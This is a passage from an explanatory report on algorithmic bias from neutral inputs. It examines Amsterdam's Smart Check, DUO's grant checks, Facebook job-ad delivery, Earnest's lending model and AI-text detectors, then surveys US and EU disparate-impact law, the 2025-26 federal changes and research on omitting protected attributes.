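| Western | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 / 60 ≈ 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50 / 60 ≈ 0.83 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 |

With these weights, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less from features that stand in for it. Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in the same pattern. The city needed nationality data to do this, but the finished model could score new applicants without it.

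In tests, the correction made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Reweighting the same data, however, is unlikely to narrow several gaps at once.

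The city then used Smart Check on almost 1,600 real applications in 2023 (from April to July according to the city's public register, or June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

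Nobody has established why the errors changed direction. The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations but not who was investigated. Chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were women, for example, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of men, the 22% difference would amount to 4.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

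In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Whether Smart Check was worse than the caseworkers

Amsterdam had also measured the bias of its own staff, which few organizations do. Its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. The first model had the opposite bias, and the pilot model was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers.

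Members of the project team disagreed with the decision to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) also quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, who points out that the city went back to a process that had its own biases. The city still claims in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost every sensitive trait. That claim is consistent with the tests on the reweighted model but not with the pilot's results.

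A council of welfare recipients and advocates told the city in March 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality might leave a bias against migrant women, or against those in certain neighborhoods.

The journalists could not check de Zwart's suspicion because they received totals for only one trait at a time. They also had to trust the city to run their tests honestly, although they saw no sign that it had altered any numbers. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from the published ones by more than rounding would explain, though they supported the same conclusions. During the pilot, the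 model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no one directly compared the two on the same applicants.

### The student-grant checks at DUO

DUO's system was much simpler. Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a points system to find those who only pretended to have moved out. The system gave each student up to 180 points based on three factors, with more points for vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the system did not learn from data and used no AI.

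DUO staff then worked through the list by hand and chose whom to visit. Contractors went to the address, and DUO decided whether the student had broken the rules. Algorithm Audit followed the 248,650 grant recipients of 2014 through these steps:

| Group of students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 22.0% |
| Rated high-risk by the points system | 36.0% |
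| Selected for a visit by staff | 63.2% |
| Visited, and cleared | 45.5% |
| Visited, and found in breach | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk rating and 6.2 times as likely to have staff select them for a visit. They were also 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

Two of the three criteria, level of education and distance from parents, account for the bias in the points system. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest levels of vocational education but 13.2% of university students, and they more often lived close to their parents. The third criterion, age, favored these students because they were older on average and older students got fewer points, but this was not enough to cancel out the other two. Someone who checked only age would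 have found a bias in these students' favor.

The staff added even more to the disparity than the points system did. Among students with the same high-risk rating, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be listed for a visit. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced. The added disparity may have come from the staff's written instructions, which didn't mention ancestry either but ruled out visits to student housing and required staff to consider whether a student was living with relatives.

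In 2019, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating. One reason is that the system could not rate students whose parents' address was unknown, and many of those students were migrants themselves. Children of non-European migrants still got too many high-risk ratings. Staff also continued to select students with a non-European background far more often than students of Dutch origin, at 3.6 times the rate.

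A defender of DUO might point out that the 2014 figures imply inspectors found a breach in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of visits to everyone else. As with Smart Check, the group that received more needless checks overall had fewer per visit. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of breaches in this group mainly to excessive checking, which explains the total but not why a larger share of visits found a breach.

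These students may have misused the grant more often, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. DUO's random samples were too small to show which. There is some reason to doubt the inspectors' findings, because DUO could take away a grant after a few conversations with neighbors and lost one in four of the court cases students brought, according to Erasmus Magazine.

The criteria were poorly justified. The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, reports a later check against random samples from 2014 and 2017. Age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. Like Duke Power, DUO relied on neutral requirements that it had never properly tested.

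The government stopped the risk-based checks in 2023, switched to random ones, and apologized in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. That November, the minister decided to cancel every fine and repayment order from the old system, which covered about 10,000 students. Refunds would cost about €47 million, and administration another €14 million. The minister acknowledged that some students who had deliberately cheated would get their money back too, because DUO had no evidence against them that it could lawfully use.

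In April 2026 the government went further and accepted that the state was liable for the harm. The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) announced offers of €2,000 plus interest to people DUO had penalized, who can ask for an individual assessment instead. The government will also offer €500 to about 12,000 people who had a visit but no penalty. It expects this compensation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030.

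### Job ads on Facebook

Advertisers on Facebook can't target job ads by gender in the Netherlands or France. But targeting only sets the possible audience, and Facebook's delivery algorithm then selects who sees the ad. A test of delivery therefore covers a later step than the study of Special Ad Audiences did.

Global Witness, a campaign group, posted real job ads on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023 and recorded who saw them. The audience was 90.9% male for jobs that men usually do, such as mechanic, and 78.6% female for jobs that women usually do, such as preschool teacher (MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). A difference in the number of men and women online at a given time could not alone explain why the two kinds of ad skewed in opposite directions.

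On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. It concluded that Meta's delivery algorithm learns from users' clicks and can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that the institute held Meta responsible for checking for stereotyping and counteracting it. Meta had not shown that it did so.

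The decision does not bind Meta, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta declined to comment on it. The company had said in 2023 that it restricts the targeting of job ads and works with outside experts on fairness, but neither addresses a complaint about how the ads are delivered.

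France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion on October 10, 2025. It gave Meta three months to make its display of job ads non-discriminatory, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The watchdog can make recommendations and publicize a refusal to follow them, but it can't impose fines. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

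These findings are weaker evidence against neutral inputs than they first appear. Meta told the Dutch institute that gender can be one of the algorithm's inputs, so the delivery system may not have been neutral even though the ads and the advertisers' targeting were. Global Witness's comparison also can't separate stereotyping from differences in experience, since most trained mechanics are men.

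In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether differences in qualifications could explain gender skew in the delivery of job ads. They compared pairs of ads for jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. Facebook showed the Instacart ad to a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, while the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. Qualifications are therefore a poor explanation for the skew on Facebook.

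### School default rates at Earnest

Until September 2017, the American student loan company Earnest used the cohort default rate of each applicant's college in its model for scoring refinancing applications. The US Department of Education publishes this rate, which is roughly the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. An applicant's score for it affected both their chance of approval and their interest rate.

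The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that scoring applicants by their college's default rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges where many people default, so an applicant could score lower because other people failed to repay. A similar objection applies to a bank that judges people by their neighborhood, but it is perhaps stronger here because people who want to refinance a student loan often have a repayment record of their own.

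Earnest and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled in 2025. Under the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its lending models every year, and keep records of their inputs and results. It also agreed to stop using the school default rate and a rule that automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

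The settlement includes no approval rates, so outsiders can't calculate an impact ratio or tell how much the default rate mattered. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, so it might not have noticed a problem. The model also wasn't the only possible source of bias. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule it without any written policy on exceptions, and the company designed a later model at least partly to reproduce earlier lending decisions.

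### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers use detectors to find out whether a student or an AI wrote an essay. "AI-written" and "human-written" are neutral categories, and the only input is the text. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

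perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A text in which every word had a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. AI-written text tends to have a low perplexity because language models usually pick likely words. People writing in a second language may also choose common words because they know fewer rare ones.

Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They used 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors judged the American essays almost perfectly but wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays. All seven agreed in flagging about a fifth of the TOEFL essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though the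 essays now contained AI edits. This is good evidence that simple wording caused the flags.

Later studies found much less bias. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024), at the test developer ETS, built their own detectors and tested them on essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported in 2023 that its false positive rates for native speakers and English learners were nearly the same on texts of at least 300 words.

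These results don't refute the earlier one, since the researchers tested different detectors. The 2023 comparison was also rough, because the two sets of essays came from writers of different ages doing different tasks. But ETS designed its detectors for one exam, and a teacher who pastes homework into a free website can't count on the same accuracy. Turnitin also has a commercial interest in its own finding. Most plausibly, detectors that rely heavily on perplexity are unreliable for non-native writers, and better training and longer texts can remove most of the bias.

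### Which parts of the systems caused the disparities

| System | Likely source of the disparity | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Labels from past investigations, and features that correlate with nationality | Why the errors changed direction in the pilot |
| DUO | Points for vocational education and living near parents, then selection by staff | Whether one group misused the grant more |
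| Facebook job ads | A delivery algorithm that learns from clicks | How much it relied on gender itself |
| Earnest | Default rates of applicants' colleges | Size of the effect, which Earnest disputes |
| Early AI detectors | Perplexity, which is lower for writers with a small vocabulary | Whether the detectors now in use have the same flaw |

DUO and Earnest are the clearest cases of harm from a neutral input, and both could have dropped the input fairly easily. DUO would still have had a large disparity without it, because its staff selected unequally even among students with the same risk rating. An audit of the points system alone would have missed most of the problem. The detectors are closer to the face recognition programs, whose errors also came from the instrument rather than from the choice of category. Smart Check's auditors can describe its errors in detail but can't trace them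 to a particular feature or label, even though the city chose an unusually transparent model.

Some parts of these systems passed their audits. When students challenged DUO's decisions, the agency upheld their objections at the same rate regardless of background, although 79% to 85% of the students who objected had a non-European background. LinkedIn showed no gender skew in the delivery experiment, and the ETS detectors showed no bias against non-native speakers. But Smart Check passed the city's test after reweighting and then failed on new applicants a few months later, so a good result on one group of people is only limited evidence of how a system will treat the next.

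These cases don't show how common such disparities are, because journalists and regulators tend to investigate systems they already suspect, and companies rarely publish their own audits. Other systems may have no reported disparities only because nobody has checked them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

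## What the law asks of a neutral model

An organization that has never audited its model may still have to defend it in court. Judges in the United States and Europe ask whether a neutral rule burdens one group more than others and, if it does, whether the organization has a good enough reason to use it. The two jurisdictions differ on how strong the reason must be and who has to prove it. American federal agencies have spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to end this kind of liability.

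### The three steps of an American claim

Take an employer whose model predicts which applicants will stay for at least a year. The inputs are work history and the distance from home to the workplace. The employer hires the highest scorers, who include 60 of the 100 applicants from group A and 42 of the 100 from group B. A rejected applicant from group B sues under Title VII. As the Office of Legal Counsel explains in its 2026 opinion, the case can go through three steps:

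1. The applicant has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

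The first step requires more than comparing group totals. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite people held most of the cannery jobs and few of the others, but the Supreme Court required them to identify the specific practice responsible. In the example, the applicant's expert might rerun the model without distance and find that it would have picked 54 people from group A and 48 from group B. That would raise the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.89, good evidence that distance causes most of the disparity. In many models, the inputs interact too much for this test. Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis.

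At the second step, the employer needs evidence that high scorers stay longer and that staying for a year matters in this job, perhaps because training is expensive. An accuracy test covers only the first point, and the care-cost algorithm would have passed such a test.

The applicant can use the same rerun at the third step. If the model without distance predicts staying just as well, the employer has little excuse for refusing it. If it does slightly worse, so that three more of the 102 people hired leave within a year, the Office of Legal Counsel would side with the employer. The Office requires an alternative to be equally effective, including in its cost, and relies partly on *Wards Cove* for this. But when Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it tied the third step to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that ruling. A 1988 opinion contains similar language, but only four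 justices joined it, so both sides have an argument.

The fact that the model never received anyone's race as an input helps the employer little at any step. It is a defense against a claim of disparate treatment, which the applicant in this case has not made.

### Objective justification in Europe

Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion would put people of some racial or ethnic origin at "a particular disadvantage". An organization that uses the criterion can objectively justify it by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. Other directives apply much the same test to sex, age, disability and religion.

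The European Court of Justice developed the test in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that kept many part-time workers out of its pension plan. Most part-time workers were women. The court said the store would have to show that the exclusion met a real business need and was suitable and necessary for meeting it.

European law requires the criterion to be necessary, so an employer must address alternatives as part of its defense. In the example, it would have to explain why it could not do without commuting distance. In the United States, the applicant has to find the better model and prove that it works. The European rule gives claimants there a considerable advantage, because they rarely have access to a company's data.

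European judges also weigh the harm against the aim. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria had mounted its meters six to seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where it said people tampered with them, and at eye level elsewhere. The rule concerned places and fraud and did not mention ethnicity. The European court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but said the practice would still be unlawful if it harmed residents out of proportion to that aim, for instance by stigmatizing the whole district. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, which also had to consider whether this was direct discrimination. The American test has no separate step for rejecting a useful and irreplaceable criterion because it does too much harm.

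Claimants don't have to explain why a criterion disadvantages them, which matters when a model is hard to interpret. The UK Supreme Court held this in *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), a case about a civil service promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify.

EU protection is narrower in that its rules on age, disability and religion apply to work but not to most consumer services. A loan model that disadvantages older customers may therefore be covered only by national law.

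### A defense for models without proxies

In 2019 the US government proposed writing something very close to the neutral-categories proposal into law. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces the Fair Housing Act, which covers home sales, rentals and mortgages. HUD's 2013 rule sets out three steps much like those of Title VII. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the act. But it warned that liability for a statistical gap alone could push organizations toward racial quotas, and it required "robust causality" between a policy and the disparity.

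HUD (2019) presented its proposal as a way of bringing the 2013 rule into line with that decision. A lender or landlord sued over a model could defeat the claim in any one of three ways:

- It could list the model's main inputs and show that none relied in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected attribute, and that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid purpose.
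- It could show that a recognized outside company produced the model and set the industry's standards, and that it was using the model as that company intended.
- It could show that a neutral expert had found the model statistically sound and free of close proxies.

The first defense combines the neutral-inputs and neutral-outputs versions of the proposal. HUD wrote that businesses had asked for protection because models were growing more complicated, and that models could help lenders reach people who had struggled to get credit. HUD expected a defendant to examine a model "piece-by-piece" and show that no factor could have caused the disparity.

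That method fails when a model uses many weak proxies, since each can pass inspection even if together they reveal a person's group. HUD did not define "close proxy" either. It said that a plaintiff could answer the defense by showing that an input was correlated with a protected class, but the text of the rule required more than correlation. Almost no lending model qualifies for the defense if any correlation counts, while almost every model does if only near-perfect substitutes count.

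A model can also produce a large disparity without proxies. Upturn (2019), a research and advocacy group, raised this objection in its comments to HUD, citing a 2007 Federal Reserve study that Congress had ordered in 2003. The study found that credit scores did not act as substitutes for race, but that Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average. A lender using such scores would have a good defense under HUD's proposal but might still reject far more Black applicants.

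The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that each defense would end the lawsuit outright, and said courts should instead treat such evidence as one factor among several. HUD had a reasonable argument for the second defense: suing the company that built a model could fix it for every user at once. But a tenant would first have to show that the company was legally responsible for landlords' decisions.

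HUD also proposed that nothing in its rules would require or encourage anyone to collect data on protected attributes, and that not having such data would not count against a defendant. Under this proposal, a lender could have removed race from its model, kept no record of it elsewhere, and faced no adverse inference for not knowing how its approval rates differed by race.

HUD dropped the three defenses from its final rule in September 2020, saying that the law on algorithms was still developing and that it would be premature to address them directly. It replaced them with a defense for any policy that predicts an outcome. A lender could invoke it by showing, for example, that the borrowers it approved from the disadvantaged group defaulted at least as often as other borrowers. Like an error rate, that comparison suffers from inframarginality, because it depends on everyone the lender approved.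 A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the 2020 rule before it took effect (HUD 2021), and HUD restored the 2013 rule in 2023.

### The federal changes of 2025 and 2026

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* reports. He told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review their existing investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the agencies have worked on their own regulations and enforcement.

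| Decision | Federal law | Main federal change | Can individuals still sue over effects alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Title VII | Justice Department opinion, June 9, 2026 | Yes |
| Home sale, rental or mortgage | Fair Housing Act | HUD proposal to remove its 2013 rule, January 14, 2026 | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Any loan | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in force since July 21, 2026 | Courts have to decide |
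| Federally funded program | Title VI | Justice Department rule, December 10, 2025 | No, since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

The most direct change for lending models came on April 22, 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The bureau had never taken that position in the law's roughly 50-year history. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. The question matters most for car loans, credit cards and student loans, because mortgage applicants can also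 rely on the Fair Housing Act.

The rule affects whether the bureau will act on a gap in approval rates, but the gap depends on the model and the applicants. A lender that changed neither had the same gap on July 22 as on July 20. The lender now has less reason to measure the gap, however, and outsiders may find it harder to see.

In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9, 2026, that the EEOC's guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The EEOC has since sent the White House a draft withdrawal of guidelines that help employers check their hiring practices for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It had already stopped investigating disparate-impact cases. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced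 the agency's new enforcement plan and warned of biases in AI hiring tools.

The housing rule was still in place in August 2026, when HUD (2026) described its repeal as a proposal, reopened the public comment period, and added a plan to remove disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. The added plan could matter more in practice because individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Once an agency removes the standard from its Title VI regulations, nobody can enforce it there.

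### Whether the law pushes employers toward quotas

The administration's main argument is that organizations may use race to avoid lawsuits. HUD points out that a housing provider may not know it has a disparity until it pays for an analysis, and may then feel compelled to use race to change the result. The employer in the example could reach the four-fifths threshold by hiring six more people from group B despite their lower scores. Choosing them because of their group would be disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the government may not force private employers to discriminate by race when the Constitution forbids the government itself to do so.

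The office would therefore keep disparate impact only as a tool for uncovering likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need only a rational reason for its practice. Commuting distance would easily pass, because people with long commutes plausibly leave sooner, and the employer would not need a study to prove it. The office takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

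*Griggs* is an obstacle to this reading because the justices ruled against Duke Power while accepting that it had no discriminatory purpose. The office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The timing of the company's tests makes this plausible as history, but the Court did not base its decision on that risk.

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states published a reply, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that the law applies only to unjustified disparities, where an organization could have used a less harmful option. On this view, an employer worried about liability can check whether it needs a requirement and drop it if it doesn't, without hiring or rejecting anyone by race. The Supreme Court said in *Inclusive Communities* that courts should likewise correct disparities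 by race-neutral means. The makers of the care-cost algorithm did something similar when they changed its label.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether such a change is race-neutral. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that removed commuting distance in order to hire more people from group B might therefore be breaking the law. But the office also says that refusing an equally good alternative can be evidence of discrimination. An employer could avoid both risks by adopting the alternative for another reason, such as lower cost, but that is an odd thing to require of someone who has just discovered a racial disparity. The office's claim about neutral actions is not yet settled law, because the support it cites is a line from *Callais* and a dissent by Justice Samuel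 Alito.

The worry about quotas is strongest when an employer can't predict whether a court will accept its justification, because matching the groups' numbers is then the safest course. The worry is much weaker when an equally effective model with a smaller disparity is available.

### State law and private lawsuits

The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, as Crowell & Moring advises clients in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The firm also expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court.

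Several states have moved in the opposite direction. On December 15, 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules covering employment, housing, lending, contracting and places open to the public. Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* describes them as codifying the state's existing case law. New York's financial regulator has told lenders that they can still be liable under state law for discriminatory effects, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), a survey by a lenders' trade association, reports that Illinois has also acted to preserve or strengthen the standard, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. A company that lends nationwide may therefore need to test its model for disparate impact even though the CFPB no longer asks about it. That could change, since Trump also told the attorney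 general to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules.

The best-known private case about a hiring model is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions.

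In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim against Workday but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned that employers may have given Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants, which could make the company their agent. Her reasoning addresses a gap that HUD's second defense might have left in housing, where a landlord could have blamed the developer, who could have denied making any decision.

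In May 2025 Lin let the age claims go forward as a nationwide collective action, open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in that period. Neither ruling decided whether the software disadvantages older people.

The administration's constitutional argument barely applies to the age claims, because American courts review age classifications far more leniently than racial ones. But an employer can defend itself against an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity, and the applicant gets no third step for proposing a better model. Two federal appeals courts have also held that the age discrimination statute allows disparate-impact claims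 by employees but not by job applicants, though their rulings do not bind the California court hearing Mobley's case.

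## What changes when demographic information is removed or added

Judges in the United States and Europe can ask whether an organization could have used a less harmful model. Perhaps the easiest alternative to test is the same model with a protected attribute removed or added. Researchers have made this comparison for jobs, crime and disease, with very different results.

### When leaving out an attribute helps

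*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) makes the best recent case for fairness through unawareness. Höltgen and Oliver agree with the critics that deleting a demographic attribute doesn't guarantee fairness, but they argue that it can shrink the gap between groups' selection rates with almost no loss of accuracy.

Their argument starts from model multiplicity, which means that many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well. Suppose an employer hires everyone with at least a 50% chance of doing the job well, and 10% of applicants have a 52% chance. If the employer rejected that 10% instead, it would be wrong about 52% of them rather than 48%, and its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points (10% of 4 points). But if they all came from a group that made up half the applicants,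 that group's selection rate would drop by 20 points.

More generally, if everyone's probability is at least c away from 50%, a model whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible can disagree with the best model about at most

ε / (2c)

of all people. In the example, that is 0.004 / 0.04, or 10%. The more people there are close to the cut-off, the more room a designer has to change the gap between groups without losing accuracy.

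Logistic regression, a common type of model, can make this gap larger than the data justify. If sex is an input, the model adds the same amount to every man's log-odds, regardless of the rest of his record. Adding 0.75 raises a probability of 90% to about 95%, but raises one of 50% to 68%. Men who score between 50% and 68% are therefore accepted, while women with identical records are rejected.

Höltgen and Oliver used census data from New York to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, first from education and sex and then from education alone.

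| Inputs | Men predicted to earn $50,000 | Women predicted to earn $50,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and sex | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Education only | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

The first model required an associate's degree from men and a master's degree from women. The second applied one standard to both, and slightly more women than men met it.

They then ran larger tests on three datasets. Two came from the US census, with 1.4 to 3.2 million records each, and were used to predict high income and employment. The third covered 69,372 people in a Swiss study of employment programs. The protected attributes were sex and race in the American data and gender and citizenship in the Swiss. Leaving out the attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and cut the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%. The largest cuts were for sex. The cuts for race were around 20%, so most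 of the racial gap remained.

### Austria's job-training algorithm

Höltgen and Oliver also examined an algorithm that Austria's public employment service developed to sort job-seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment. Only people at medium risk would be offered expensive training, because it was expected to help them most. The published version of the model lowered women's scores for being women, and lowered them again for care obligations, which it counted only for women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group, which would not get training. Defenders said the model reflected people's real chances on the labor market. After legal and political disputes, Austria had still not put the algorithm into use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote.

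They didn't have the Austrian data, so they built similar models from the Swiss records. A person counted as high-risk if the model gave them less than a 25% chance of being employed for at least six of the next 24 months. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Men rated high-risk | Women rated high-risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
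| Logistic regression, without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Boosted decision trees, with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted decision trees, without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

Removing gender from the decision-tree model would have kept about a quarter of the women in the high-risk group from losing access to training, and the model would have ranked people almost as well. This is good evidence that the gender penalty wasn't needed for accuracy, but weaker evidence about the policy as a whole, since nobody knows whether people at medium risk benefit most from training.

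Höltgen and Oliver suggest building models both with and without protected attributes, and asking anyone who includes one to justify that choice. They don't recommend leaving these attributes out by default.

### When leaving out an attribute hurts

A model that ignores sex gives the same prediction to men and women with the same record, so it overestimates one group and underestimates the other. Women in the New York data were less likely than men with the same education to earn $50,000, so ignoring sex raised their scores. The higher scores would help women if they were used to grant loans, but overestimation hurts a group when high scores lead to jail.

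In many American jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, but COMPAS scores don't take sex into account. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men, according to the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A woman with a score of 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a score of 5, and this two-point difference held across the scale. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore hold women to a stricter standard than men. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) reports the same problem in the violence score of the Public Safety Assessment, another tool that American courts use.

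Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that considering gender at sentencing violated his right to due process. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that gender made the predictions more accurate, which also helped defendants. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out, the court did not decide whether the practice violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

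Separate tools for men and women also have drawbacks. People may trust the courts less if two defendants with the same record get different scores because of their sex. And because COMPAS predicts arrests, part of the difference between the sexes may come from policing. But a score that ignores sex also sets unequal standards, since the same score means a different risk for men and women.

### Race in medical predictions

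Doctors have argued about the same question for race. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used national health survey data on about 18,000 adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index. Guidelines suggest screening people whose risk is above about 1.5%. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes, so the race-blind model would have missed some who needed screening. Among White patients with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% had diabetes. Adding race to the model largely fixed these errors, while adding family history, income and other facts did not.

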